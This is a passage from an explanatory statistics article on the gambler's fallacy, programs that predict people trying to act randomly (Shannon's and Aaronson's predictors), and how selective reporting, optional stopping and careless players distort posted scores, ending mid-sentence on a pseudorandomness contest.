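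According to the study's abstract, reproduced by Decision Science News, the bettors apparently won more after winning because they chose safer odds, and lost more after losing because they chose riskier odds. They had not become better at predicting sports. Xu and Harvey interpret this as the gambler's fallacy. Xu (2020) explains that winners chose safer bets because they worried their luck would run out, while losers took bigger risks because they expected their luck to turn.

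A bet that wins 72% of the time can still lose money. At fair odds, a $1 bet of this kind earns a profit of only 39 cents when it wins and loses the dollar the other 28% of the time, so the bettor breaks even on average. After the bookmaker takes a margin, the bettor loses money on average.

The figures could arise even if no one changed their bets. Suppose 5% of bettors always back heavy favorites and win 95% of the time, while everyone else wins 45.5% of the time, and every bet is independent of the bettor's earlier results. As winning streaks get longer, the bettors who back favorites make up a growing share of those still on one, which gives the win rates in the last column.

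| Wins in a row so far | Xu and Harvey's bettors | Imaginary bettors who never change |
|---|---|---|
| All bets | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 49% | 50% |
| 2 | 57% | 55% |
| 3 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 | 72% | 70% |

Xu and Harvey reject this kind of explanation, and gave a 2015 follow-up the subtitle *No selection effect*. The claim that bettors believed in the gambler's fallacy depends heavily on whether individuals changed their bets. Even if they did, they might have chosen safer odds after a win to protect the money rather than because they expected to lose. Neither explanation requires a rise in skill.

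Some bettors may still be better than others, since sports results aren't pure chance. In a thesis on online betting, Xu found that some gamblers consistently made higher profits or smaller losses than their peers, and attributed this to their ability to control losses. Identifying such gamblers requires looking at their returns or comparing their win rates with the rates implied by the odds, because a raw win rate mostly reflects how safe their bets were.

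### Will people pay for predictions of a coin flip?

People also see hot hands in others who predict chance events. For example, players of a popular Chinese lottery have paid commission to copy the choices of previous winners. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) showed in a laboratory that people would pay for predictions of coin flips after a few earlier predictions had come true. Those who did well on a statistics test were just as likely to pay.

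In *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 750 students in Singapore. Each student started with 300 points, worth 6 Singapore dollars, and bet on five coin flips. A correct bet returned double the stake. In nearly all sessions, participants supplied the coins and a different volunteer flipped each time, so that nobody would suspect the experimenters of controlling the result.

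Each student had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one coin flip. Students could spend 10 points to open an envelope before its flip, or open it afterward for free.

To ensure that some students would see a streak of correct predictions, the researchers predicted "heads" to half of them and "tails" to the other half, so one half was certain to receive a correct first prediction. They split the predictions again for each later flip, so about a quarter of the students saw two correct predictions, an eighth saw three and a sixteenth saw four. Among the 750 students, 85 saw three correct predictions in a row and 44 saw four. Fraudsters can sell stock tips the same way, by sending opposite forecasts to different people and then asking for money from those who happened to receive the correct ones.

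Only some students were shown, with a diagram, exactly how this system worked before the first bet. Separately, the researchers asked some students to pay 10 points for the predictions and others to donate the 10 points to a charity in exchange for them. The table shows how many students paid or donated for the next prediction after a streak of correct predictions.

| Group | After three correct | After four correct |
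|---|---|---|
| Pay, no explanation | 27% | 36% |
| Pay, full explanation | 12% | 16% |
| Donate, no explanation | 68% | 90% |
| Donate, full explanation | 32% | 45% |

Students who bought a prediction generally followed it after a streak of correct predictions. Students who paid or donated also bet more, by about 27% on the third flip and 40% on the fifth.

Paying for a prediction can be reasonable for a student who doesn't know where the predictions come from. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that some trick makes her envelopes always right. Four correct predictions would occur by luck only one time in 16, so seeing them should raise her estimate to about 14%. She should then give the fifth prediction a 57% chance of being right, so paying 10 points for it is worthwhile if she plans to bet more than about 72. Once she hears the full explanation, she no longer has this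 reason to pay, because she knows that someone was bound to get four correct predictions and that it happened to be her.

Powdthavee and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that the explanation eliminated the effect of a correct streak on paying. The percentages after three correct predictions correspond to 6 of 22 students without the explanation and 3 of 25 with it, a difference that could easily be luck. From their regression, they calculate that informed students who had seen three correct predictions were 0.3 percentage points less likely to pay than uninformed students who had not. But the three coefficients they add to get this figure sum to an increase of 5.9 points.

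They also conclude that asking for donations can completely offset the effect of the explanation. Donors who knew how the system worked were about as likely to want the next prediction as uninformed buyers were. But the explanation more than halved the share who donated after three correct predictions, from 68% to 32%, so it probably worked on donors too. Asking for donations also gave students a reason to contribute that didn't depend on believing in the predictor. The researchers suggest that some students hoped a good deed would keep their luck going, and students could still hope this after learning about the envelopes.

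## How well can a simple program predict people who try to be random?

Someone who tries to press two keys at random tends to repeat certain short patterns, and a program that counts these patterns can guess the next key more than half of the time. People usually say such programs are right about 70% of the time. The best large set of data on people imitating coin flips points to a figure below 60%, although a program that plays against one person for a long time might do better.

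### The penny-matching machines

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses by flipping a coin wins half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. So a machine that plays to match can win more than half the time in the long run only if its opponent's choices aren't random, and its share of wins is the share of choices it predicts correctly.

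David Hagelbarger built such a machine out of relays at Bell Laboratories. In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), he suggested that a computer that could adjust to a changing environment might be valuable to the telephone industry, which served many people with changing needs.

*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes SEER's rules. SEER was always in one of eight states, depending on whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated its choice or switched, and whether it had won the last play. Each state had a counter from −3 to +3 that went up by one when repeating would have won and down by one when switching would have won. The narrow range kept old plays from outweighing recent ones.

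SEER's choice depended on its counter and on whether it had won on its last two visits to the same state. If it had won both times, it followed the counter. If it had won once, it followed the counter three times in four. If it had lost both times, it chose at random.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. He described it in a 1953 memo, which Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes at length. It used the same eight situations, seen from the human player's side, and stored only what the player had done the last two times each one came up. Suppose a player loses, switches and loses again. If he switched again both of the last two times this happened, the machine predicts that he will switch again now. If he switched once and stayed once, it chooses at random.

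The two engineers connected their machines and let them play several thousand games against each other. Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software, and Shannon's rule won all ten 200-play games, taking 56% of the plays overall. They also wrote a third program, which finds the longest recent stretch of play that has occurred before and predicts that the opponent will continue it the same way. It beat both older machines, winning 56% to 57% of the plays.

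Those contests don't show how well the machines would do against people. Breazu and colleagues tried their program on some people and report that it usually won, but they published no scores because the results varied too much from person to person.

A program can win most games without a high prediction rate. Satat and Raskar's *The Mind Reader Game* describes a modern version that combines the guesses of several predictors, some taken directly from Hagelbarger and Shannon. The first side to win 25 rounds wins the game. A program that guessed 55% of rounds correctly would win about three games out of four, and one that guessed 60% correctly would win more than nine out of ten, so someone who keeps losing to such a program may be only slightly predictable.

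### Aaronson's program and its web versions

The best-known program of this kind comes from a class that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson taught at Berkeley. Students typed "f" or "d", and the program predicted their next key. Nick Merrill quotes Aaronson's account in the notes to his own web version, *aaronson-oracle* (2016), published under the name elsehow. Aaronson recalled prediction rates between 70% and 80%, and he couldn't beat the program even though he knew how it worked. For one student, who said he "just used his free will", the program was right exactly 50% of the time.

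Aaronson told Merrill that, for each of the 32 possible sequences of five presses, the basic program counted how often the player had pressed "f" next and how often "d". It then looked up the player's five most recent presses and guessed whichever key had followed them more often.

He mentioned two possible improvements that Merrill's version doesn't have. When the player hasn't yet pressed enough keys for the five-press counts to be useful, the program can use sequences of three or four instead. It can also start with counts from earlier players, in the hope that the new player will be similar.

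Adam Pearce's web version uses the last four presses, so it has only 16 sequences to keep track of. Suppose someone has pressed the left and right keys in this order:

L L R L R R L L R L L R L R L L R L

The last four presses are LLRL. That sequence has occurred three times before, and the player pressed R next twice and L once, so the program guesses R. The table shows this guess and the next three.

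| Press | Last four presses | What followed them before | Guess | Player presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | LLRL | R, L, R | R | R |
| 20 | LRLR | R, L | L (tie) | L |
| 21 | RLRL | L | L | R |
| 22 | LRLR | R, L, L | L | L |

The sequence LRLR appears twice in the table. The first time, its counts are tied, so Pearce's program guesses left, as it does in any tie. By the second time, the player's press 20 has broken the tie.

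The program has no built-in theory of how people behave. If a player prefers the right key, avoids long runs or keeps repeating a short pattern, the counts will reflect it. But the program needs separate data for every sequence, so it has almost nothing to base its first guesses on.

### How far does alternating too often explain it?

People who try to look random switch between the two outcomes too often, as you would expect from someone who commits the gambler's fallacy. A simple program can therefore predict them by guessing that every press will differ from the one before. Its accuracy equals the share of presses on which the person switches, so if someone switches 60% of the time, it is right 60% of the time.

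For *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2016) asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to make up 50 strings of eight coin flips each, with 30 seconds for each string. To encourage effort, they said they would pay only people whose flips a computer could not confidently identify as human. After removing 53 people who seemed not to be trying, they had 14,050 strings from 281 people.

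These people switched on 52.16% of flips, barely more than the 50% expected from a fair coin, so a program that always guessed a switch would have been right about 52% of the time.

A program can do slightly better by looking at the last three flips. The table shows how often people chose heads next.

| Last three flips | Followed by heads |
|---|---|
| THT | 60% |
| HTT | 54% |
| TTH | 52% |
| TTT | 52% |
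| HHH | 48% |
| THH | 46% |
| HHT | 45% |
| HTH | 44% |

People who had just alternated twice, as in THT, tended to alternate again. But after HHT they were more likely to add a second tail than to go back to heads, perhaps to balance the two heads, so a program that always guesses a switch would be wrong more often than right in this case. If all eight three-flip patterns were equally common, a program that guessed the more common next flip after each pattern would be right about 54% of the time.

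Other people have shown a stronger tendency to switch. Kleinberg and colleagues reprint figures based on a 1997 article by Rapoport and Budescu, in which the chance of a switch after three identical outcomes was 70%, compared with 52% in the new data. Someone who followed all of the older probabilities would switch on about 59% of flips. A program that always predicted a switch would therefore be right about 59% of the time, well short of 70% accuracy.

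### What is the most that eight flips allow?

A longer history might contain patterns that three flips don't show, so Kleinberg and colleagues asked how well anyone could predict the eighth flip of a string from the first seven. Because there are only 128 possible sequences of seven flips, they counted how often people had followed each one with heads and used that share as the forecast. They tested the forecasts on strings they had left out of the counts.

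The paper scores the forecasts by squared error. If the forecast chance of heads is 0.6, the error is 0.4² = 0.16 when heads comes up and 0.6² = 0.36 when tails comes up. Always forecasting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25. The lookup table reduced the average error only to 0.2425.

This figure puts a limit on the prediction rate. Let *p* be the true chance of heads after a particular sequence. The best forecast is *p* itself, and its average squared error is

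*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25 − (*p* − 0.5)²

So the improvement over 0.25 equals the squared distance between *p* and one half, which averages 0.25 − 0.243 = 0.007 over all sequences.

Someone who has to name an outcome will name the more likely one and be right with a chance of one half plus the distance between *p* and one half. The best possible prediction rate is therefore one half plus the average distance. An average can't exceed the square root of the average square. For example, distances of 0 and 0.1 have an average of 0.05, while the square root of their average square is 0.071. This gives

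prediction rate ≤ 0.5 + √0.007 ≈ 58%

A program would reach the limit only if every sequence were equally informative. But some are much more informative than others, as the three-flip table shows, so the best achievable rate is probably between 54% and 58%.

Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) reported a slightly larger error of 0.2439 in a later version of the paper that used 21,975 strings from 471 people. The limit on accuracy calculated from those data is also about 58%.

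Both limits may be a little too low, because the lookup table's probabilities are estimates. In the 2016 data, the table had only about 100 strings for estimating each of its 128 probabilities. If the strings are independent, errors in those estimates add about 0.0025 to the squared error. Removing that error would raise the limit from about 58% to about 60%. The same adjustment to the larger data set gives a limit of 59%.

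People's tendency to alternate too often explains little of the lookup table's improvement in prediction. A forecast based only on the 52.16% switching rate would reduce the squared error by about 0.0005, or 6% of the table's improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues also adapted Matthew Rabin's model, in which people treat coin flips as if they were balls drawn from a small urn, and a later model by Rabin and Vayanos. The better of the two achieved 12% of the table's improvement.

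The rest doesn't seem to require very complicated patterns. In the 2017 version, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a decision tree, which makes its forecast from the answers to a series of questions about familiar features of the string, such as the number of heads, the share of switches and the lengths of runs. A tree with only five questions achieved 64% of the table's improvement. The researchers conclude that behavioral scientists had mostly identified the right features but had not combined them well.

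### Why might a program do better against one person?

The lookup table combined everyone's flips, which hides any habits that differ between people. Suppose one person switches on 70% of presses and another on 30%. Together they switch half the time, so a shared table shows no tendency. A program that keeps separate counts for each person could be right 70% of the time with both. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that separate models for different people would reduce the error, as would data on how quickly each person responded.

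The researchers also removed some of the most predictable people. For the 2016 analysis, they excluded anyone who produced 20 or more strings from a list of overused ones. For the 2017 version, they excluded 167 of 638 people for repeating the same string in more than five rounds. This was sensible in a study of people trying to be random, but a key-press game has no such filter, so a bored visitor who taps the same rhythm fifty times raises the program's accuracy.

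Long strings may also be easier to predict than short ones. The 2016 study included another 120 people who made up strings of 15 flips. The lookup table built from the eight-flip strings predicted their fifteenth flip with a squared error of 0.2369, even though it used only the previous seven flips and came from different people. By the calculation above, that error corresponds to a prediction rate of about 61%. This is no longer a strict limit, because a table built from the longer strings might do better.

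But a program that learns from one person has much less data. Suppose a player presses one particular key 70% of the time after a certain four-press sequence. The table shows how likely the program is to guess that next press correctly.

| Times the program has seen the sequence before | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 11 | 67% |
| Very many | 70% |

If the player used all 16 four-press sequences equally often, each would appear 11 times in about 180 presses. For the 32 five-press sequences, this would take about 350 presses. Players with strong habits use some sequences far more than others, so the program learns the frequent ones sooner.

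Pearce writes in his *Aaronson Oracle* that the program is typically right around 70% of the time, and Critical Web Design's *8.1 Randomness*, which dates his page to 2019, repeats the figure. Neither Aaronson's account nor Pearce's page gives the number of players or presses it is based on. For a program to be right 70% of the time, the average distance between *p* and one half must be at least 0.2, so the average squared distance must be at least 0.04. That is more than five times the predictability Kleinberg and colleagues found in their pooled strings. Personal habits could explain the difference for some players, especially those who press quickly and carelessly, but 70% is a doubtful estimate of the average without a record of everyone's games.

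A program that predicts a player's next move correctly 70% of the time will still rarely predict a long run of moves without a mistake. If each guess has a 70% chance of being right whatever came before, the chance of getting ten in a row right is under 3%, and the chance of getting 250 in a row right is smaller than that of correctly guessing 128 coin flips. Cryptographers can therefore use human play as a source of randomness despite its patterns. *Games for extracting randomness* describes software that obtains 128 almost perfectly random bits from a person's moves in a game in less than two minutes.

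### Does the program improve as people keep playing?

Ilya Perederiy made a key-press game that keeps two counters for every sequence of five presses, as Aaronson's program did. The player loses $1 of imaginary money when the program guesses correctly and gains $1.05 when it guesses wrong.

Because of the extra five cents, someone who presses at random gains 2.5 cents per press on average. The player loses money in the long run only if the program predicts more than 51.2% of presses correctly. If it predicts 70% correctly, the player would lose about $77 over 200 presses.

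Perederiy tested the program against random input by running it on 200 pseudo-random presses 100,000 times. FlowingData quotes his results, an average prediction rate of 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. This matches the standard error for 200 guesses at a fair coin. Against a random player, the program therefore has only about a 2% chance of exceeding 57%, which is two standard deviations above the average.

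The 57% is the threshold above which random pressing becomes an unlikely explanation in a game of about 200 presses, though Hackaday presents it as the program's success rate against people. The same threshold would be 64% after 50 presses and about 53% after 1,000.

Perederiy also analyzed logged games from his site. Hackaday reports, without giving percentages, that the program tended to be more accurate in games with more presses, except in games of over 1,000 presses. Perederiy suspected that some players in those games had used a random number generator, since few people would press keys by hand for so long.

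The general rise in accuracy is consistent with a program that is still building up its counts. After 50 presses it has seen each five-press sequence fewer than twice on average, so many of its guesses are little better than a coin flip. But the comparison is between different people, and those who stop early may differ from those who continue. Players might also fall into simpler patterns as they get tired or bored. Separating these explanations would require comparing the same players' early and late presses in long games.

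The drop above 1,000 presses fits Perederiy's explanation. If a third of the longest games came from random number generators and the program predicted the other players 65% of the time, its average accuracy over those games would be 60%.

Perederiy also considered longer or shorter sequences. Shorter ones need fewer presses to fill, so they should work sooner, but he worried that players could keep track of them in their heads and avoid repeating themselves.

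### Is the player trying to be random or to win?

Against a player whose presses are truly random, any program is right 50% of the time on average. Merrill ran his version on a pseudo-random number generator and confirmed that it had no unfair advantage. A person could also hold a program to that average by memorizing a long random string and typing it in, as long as the string doesn't run out.

Aaronson's student's score is only weak evidence that he pressed keys almost randomly. A program that could predict someone 55% of the time in the long run would still, by chance, be right 50% of the time or less in about 18% of games of 100 presses. The score is not evidence of free will, because coin flips would be just as hard to predict.

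Pearce's program always makes the same guess after the same history, so a player who knows its rule can work out the guess and press the other key. This beats the program more reliably than pressing randomly. *This Programme Can Read Your Mind*, a blog post, describes a second program that used this method and made Pearce's program guess wrong every time. The post reconstructs Pearce's rule from his description, without reference to the original program. The second program starts by pressing right, because Pearce's guesses left until it has enough data. After that, it counts which key followed earlier occurrences of the last four presses, uses the counts to work out Pearce's guess, and presses the opposite key.

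Aaronson lost to his own program even though he knew its rule. To use that knowledge, he would have had to remember up to 64 counts, two for each of the 32 sequences, and update one after every press. Without a computer, most people can at best guess some of such a program's predictions.

Random play would usually keep the program's accuracy near 50%. Over 200 presses, a random player would hold it to 40% or less only about once in 350 games. Someone who does this repeatedly has found a way to anticipate the program and is not just unusually good at being random.

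Different instructions can also produce different prediction rates, even if the people are equally good at being random. Kleinberg and colleagues asked people to imitate a coin. Pearce asks visitors to press the keys randomly and as fast as they can, while the games by Perederiy and by Satat and Raskar reward players for making the program guess wrong. A player who is trying to win may react to each success or failure, which creates habits that could not arise in the coin-flip study, where nobody was guessing against the participants. Shannon designed his eight situations to catch such reactions. The player may also learn to exploit the program.

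A program can limit how often an opponent beats it by sometimes choosing at random, as Shannon's machine did. Suppose a player knows the machine's rule and remembers everything it does. If he did the same thing the last two times one of the eight situations came up, the machine will predict that he will do it again, and he can win for certain by doing the opposite. His last two actions in that situation then differ, so the next time it comes up the machine chooses at random and he wins only half of the time. If he repeats his latest action on that play, the machine will predict another repeat the time after that, and he can again win for certain. He can alternate between certain wins and coin flips, but he can never have two certain wins in a row in the same situation. In the long run he can win at most 75% of plays, which leaves the machine with a prediction rate of 25%, compared with zero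 for Pearce's program against the same kind of opponent.

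## Why can scores posted online mislead?

Players who do well against a key-press program sometimes post its accuracy, which can be far below the 70% that people usually quote for such programs. One player who tried Merrill's version reported between 48% and 55% in a note titled *the Aaronson Oracle*. Another wrote that they could generally hold such a program to between 30% and 40%, and had reached 25% on shorter runs. In a January 2026 discussion of a similar game, someone reported 50% on the first try. But that program can decline to guess, and it had made only two guesses, one right and one wrong.

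Two guesses reveal very little about a program's accuracy, since a program that is right 70% of the time will get exactly one of two guesses right 42% of the time. The player who reported 30% to 40% had 37% on the screen while writing, but didn't say how many presses that score was based on. If every guess were a coin flip, a program would score 37% or less in fewer than one in 100 games of 100 presses, but in about one in eight games of 20 presses. The player also suspected the display, which had once shown 0% beside a list of recent guesses that were mostly right.

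Even when a posted score is accurate and comes from a long game, readers can't tell how many other people played and didn't post their scores, which is a more serious limitation.

### How much difference does it make who posts?

*Selective reporting* means that a result's chance of being made public depends on what the result is. Suppose a program correctly predicts 60% of each person's presses in the long run, and 10,000 people make 100 presses each. By luck, about 270 people will see a score of 50% or less and may feel they have beaten the program. If all of them post their scores and 1% of the other players do, there will be about 370 posts. In about 74% of those posts, the program will have done no better than a coin flip, and the average posted score will be 52%.

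The distortion reverses if people prefer to post the program's successes. The newsletter post *The magnet 082 take this online test* reported that the program had scored "an impressive 71%" after a couple of hundred presses. In the imaginary game, about 250 people would see 70% or more. The table shows what happens if this is the group in which everyone posts.

| Who posts | Scores of 50% or less | Scores of 70% or more | Average score |
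|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| All who saw 50% or less, and 1% of the rest | 74% | 1% | 52% |
| All who saw 70% or more, and 1% of the rest | 1% | 72% | 68% |

The program and the games are the same in all three rows. Collecting more posts wouldn't help, because 100,000 players would produce ten times as many posts with the same averages.

The odds of a result among posts equal its odds among all players multiplied by how many times likelier people are to post that result than any other. In the first example, the odds of a score of 50% or less are about 1 to 36 among all players. Because people are 100 times likelier to post such a score, its odds among posts are about 100 to 36, so it appears in about 74% of posts.

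This rule can be applied to real posts only where the full results are also public, as they are for large AI conferences. *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (Zhu, Yin and Zhang, 2025) records what authors said about their own papers in discussions of these conferences on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The conferences accepted 30.4% of papers on average, but the average acceptance rate among posted outcomes was 62.6% on Zhihu and 56.9% on Reddit. By the rule, authors were roughly four times as likely to post an acceptance as a rejection on Zhihu, and three times as likely on Reddit.

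The rejections that people did post also had unusually high review scores. Their average score would have been in the top 1% to 20% of all rejected papers, depending on the conference. Zhu and colleagues think that authors with good scores were more likely to complain about being rejected. Correcting for the shortage of rejections would therefore not be enough, because the posted ones don't represent the rest. Key-press games may have the same problem if most people who post a defeat lost by a remarkable margin.

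Wordle is a daily game in which players have six tries to guess a five-letter word. According to NewsNation's *What are the chances of winning Wordle on the first guess?*, about 1% of the results on Twitter were correct first guesses, and only 1% to 4% were failures. The answers came from a list of about 2,300 words, so any one opening word should be right about 0.04% of the time. The rate of first-guess wins on Twitter was over 20 times higher. Either people who won on the first guess were much more likely to post their results than other players, or some of them already knew the answer.

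### Trying again and stopping early

Several commenters on Boing Boing's article about Shannon's machine said they had needed more than one attempt. One lost the first round, one won two games out of three, and one wrote "Third time's the charm". If they had posted only their winning scores, readers could not have distinguished those wins from wins on the first attempt.

*Optional stopping* means deciding when to stop playing, or which attempt to count, after seeing the score. It has the greatest effect on short games. Suppose a program predicts a player no better than a coin flip. It will score 40% or less in 38% of games with 10 guesses. If the player tries three such games and posts only the program's lowest score, the chance that it is 40% or less rises to 76%. With 100 guesses per game, the chance is only 3% for one game and 8% for the lowest of three.

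Players can also stop in the middle of a game, since most of these programs show a running score. Take the program that is right 60% of the time, and suppose a player goes on until it has made more wrong guesses than right ones. Let *x* be the chance that this ever happens. The player gets ahead on the first press with probability 0.4. Otherwise the player is one behind and has to gain a lead of one twice over, which has probability *x*². So

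*x* = 0.4 + 0.6*x*²

and the solution that applies here is *x* = 2/3. Two-thirds of players could therefore post a score below 50% if they were patient and chose their moment. After exactly 100 presses, fewer than 2% of them would have such a score.

Much of that two-thirds comes from the first few presses, when a lead means very little. But even if players ignored any lead before the tenth press, 41% would still get a chance to stop while ahead. A rule such as "play 100 presses and post the result" removes this chance if the player sets it before starting and follows it only once.

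### Choosing when to predict

People who choose when to predict can get an average score above chance on a fair coin. In the three-flip example given earlier, calling tails after every head produces an average score of 7/12, or 58%. The *pooled rate*, which is all players' correct predictions divided by all their predictions, is still 50%.

Miller and Sanjurjo give the example of a forecaster who makes a prediction only after a share price has moved in the same direction several times, and always predicts a reversal. Even if price movements are random, the forecaster's expected success rate over three months is better than chance. The advantage shrinks in longer records but can still be large enough to mislead. In the simulations by Ritzwoller and Romano described earlier, someone who calls tails only after three heads in a row will average a success rate of about 54% in 100 coin flips. The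 Cornell bettors' results correspond to almost the same rate, but selective prediction can't explain them because the bettors had to bet on every shot.

A program can legitimately raise its prediction rate by choosing when to guess. When people made up coin flips for Kleinberg and colleagues, they followed tails, heads, tails with heads 60% of the time. A program that guessed only after this pattern would have a true prediction rate of 60%, compared with about 54% if it guessed every flip, but it would guess only about one flip in eight. Scores for programs that can pass should therefore include both the prediction rate and the share of presses on which the program guesses.

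### Streaks that people pick out afterwards

A long record will contain surprising streaks by luck alone. In 2023 the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik raised concerns about a run of 46 online games in which Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, won 45 and drew one. Chess.com, where Nakamura played the games, asked a statistician to investigate and supplied the data.

Rosenthal (2025) uses coin flips to explain the problem in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*. Twelve flips of a fair coin have a 1 in 4,096 chance of all landing heads. But when he simulated 10,000 flips many times, about 70% of the simulations contained a run of at least 12 heads. Similarly, if 100 people each played 100 presses against a key-press program with no skill, and their games were treated as one long record, there would be about a 70% chance that the program guessed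 wrong 12 times in a row somewhere in it, and a screenshot of that streak would look like evidence of something other than chance.

Chess is more complicated because the chance of winning depends on the opponent. Rosenthal estimated it from the two players' ratings, which are numbers that go up when a player does better than expected. Using 293,047 games by seven top players, he fitted this formula for White's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half:

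expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*A* − *B* + 18)/381))

*A* is White's rating, *B* is Black's, and the 18 accounts for the small advantage of moving first. He fitted another formula for the chance of a draw, and could then calculate how likely any streak was against the opponents Nakamura actually faced.

The streak of 46 games had a probability of about 1 in 521. Nakamura's least likely streak, 41 games in 2020, had a probability of 1 in 6,943. But he had played 57,421 games on the site. Rosenthal simulated all of them 10,000 times, with the same opponents and ratings, and 45% of the simulated careers contained a streak at least as unlikely as the 41-game one. He also checked whether Nakamura had too many unlikely streaks. The most surprising result was that four streaks had probabilities of 1 in 2,437 or less, which happened in about 12% of the simulations.

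Nakamura's longest streak, of 121 games, wasn't especially unlikely. His opponents were rated on average more than 1,400 points below him, and he had about a 13% chance of drawing at most one game and winning the rest.

Kramnik objected that the analysis mixed games with different time limits and that Nakamura's games had influenced the formulas. Rosenthal repeated the analysis with only three-minute games and with formulas fitted to other players' games. The least likely streak then became slightly less surprising, and 55% of the simulations matched it.

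He assumes the players' ratings are correct. He points out that someone who cheated in every game could earn a rating so high that long winning streaks would look normal. His result means the streaks are not evidence of cheating, but a study of streaks can't show that a player is honest.

In the chess data, Nakamura's raw results in consecutive games had a correlation of nearly 0.1, but almost none remained after Rosenthal subtracted the expected score from each result. Wins and losses alone therefore make Nakamura look streakier than results adjusted for his opponents' strength do. The choice of opponents affects the raw figure. Ratings also change after every game, so they may already include some of the effect of a good or bad spell.

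### Careless players and automated ones

Some people who take an online test don't try to follow its instructions. A 2017 study of 3,400 people aged 4 to 91 used online tasks, such as making up the results of 12 coin flips, and reported that the ability to make random choices peaks at about age 25, according to Axios' *Our ability to make random, “creative” choices peaks at 25* (2017).

The Pudding (2022), an online magazine, obtained the data and noticed that some participants had given the same answer every time, such as ten ones for ten rolls of a die. When it left out these answers, the decline in old age disappeared. The researchers had kept them because every sequence is equally likely, so they saw no principled way to decide which to exclude.

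This argument is correct for coins but less convincing for people. In 12 flips, a real coin lands the same way every time in about one of 2,000 attempts, so if all 3,400 participants had flipped coins, one or two would have produced such a sequence. Any more than that probably came from people who misunderstood the task or were bored. If such people are more common at some ages, they can create an age trend unrelated to the ability to be random.

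The Pudding also repeated three of the tasks with its own readers and received over 50,000 responses. It found no clear relationship between age and randomness, with or without the uniform answers. The readers were volunteers who had just seen a message that raised doubts about the original study, so they may have differed from the original participants. Still, the results don't support a peak in randomness at age 25.

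A few careless players can noticeably raise the average score of a program that predicts key presses. Suppose 5% of players hold down one key, and the program predicts them correctly 98% of the time. If it predicts everyone else correctly 58% of the time, its average score will be 60%.

Automated players can have a much larger effect, in either direction. Suppose 1,000 people make 100 presses each, and the program is right 60% of the time. Someone then runs a script that works out the program's next guess and presses the other key 100,000 times. The script made half of all the presses, so the pooled rate falls from 60% to 30%. The average of the players' scores barely changes, because the script counts as only one of 1,001 players.

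The pooled rate is the better measure when players can choose when to predict or when to stop, but it gives the most active players a lot of weight. Both the pooled rate and the average of the players' percentages are worth reporting, along with how many presses the most active players made. A large difference between the pooled rate and the average is a reason to look at the individual games.

### Deciding in advance what will count

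Fourmilab, the programmer John Walker's website, has hosted an online experiment since 1997 that guards against most of these problems. It tests *retropsychokinesis*, the supposed ability to influence random data that a device has already generated but nobody has looked at. For example, a player might try to make a pendulum on the screen swing more widely. The swing depends on 1,024 random bits (zeros and ones), and a bit counts as a hit if it moves the pendulum the way the player wants.

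Walker and Watkins explain in *RetroPsychoKinesis Experiments* that the server saves a copy of the bits before sending them, so the results don't depend on the player's honesty. According to the instructions in Fourmilab's *RetroPsychoKinesis Pendulum Experiment*, the player must also choose before each run whether it is a demonstration, a practice run or an "on the record" experiment. Only "on the record" runs enter the statistics, and they do so whatever the score, so a player who gets a bad result can't decide afterwards that it was only practice.

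The results Fourmilab published cover 657,863 runs and 673,651,712 bits. Players scored 664 more hits than half the number of bits, a rate of 50.0001%. Luck alone typically produces a difference of about 13,000 hits in that many bits, so players as a group showed no ability to influence them.

The published figures also seem to show a trace of optional stopping. The 13,766 people who did exactly one run had a combined 9,452 fewer hits than half of their bits. Luck would produce a gap that large less than one time in a million. It probably arose because people were slightly more likely to leave after a bad first score. A small difference would be enough, such as 39% leaving after a below-average first run and 35% after an above-average one.

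Scores from one-time players alone can make beginners seem to push random bits in the wrong direction, because they leave out people who had a good first run and stayed. The full record includes those people, so it doesn't have this bias. When each bit is a coin flip, no stopping rule changes the expected pooled rate, as long as every run counts. But a program that predicts key presses learns about a player during the game. If people leave when they are losing, the most predictable players make fewer presses, and the pooled rate understates how well the program would do if everyone stayed.

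Fourmilab's count of 37,206 subjects may overstate how many people took part, because each "subject" is an email address or nickname, and one person may have used several. One subject did 51,926 runs, 8% of the total, and scored slightly below half. Leaving that subject out would raise the excess from 664 hits to about 3,000, which is still well within the range of luck.

Some laboratory researchers have made their data public as they collected them. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* describes how several laboratories did this when they repeated an experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem on whether people can sense future events. The data went straight into a public archive, and anyone could read reports of the results in real time. The researchers could not quietly drop a session or wait for a favorable moment to announce a result. Walleczek, von Stillfried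 and colleagues (2025) adopted the same procedures for another test of Bem's claim in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*.

### Counting everyone who played

A site that logs every game can count all the results, including those players choose not to post. Polymarket, where people bet on future events, has a public record of trades, and Bloomberg used it to examine every account active since the beginning of 2025. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* reports that almost twice as many accounts had lost at least $1,000 as had gained that much. One person can have several accounts, though, so the number of people may be different. The figures also measure money rather than how often predictions were correct, and the two can differ, as they do in sports betting.

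An online pseudorandomness contest shows how much the best results can differ from the full results. In the first round, 62 people each wrote a string of 150 zeros and ones, trying to make it look random. The organizer mixed these with 62 strings from a computer. In the second round, 27 entrants, one of them a team of two, estimated the probability that each of the 124 strings was truly random.

The organizer scored every entry. For each string, an entrant received

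1 − 4 × (error)²

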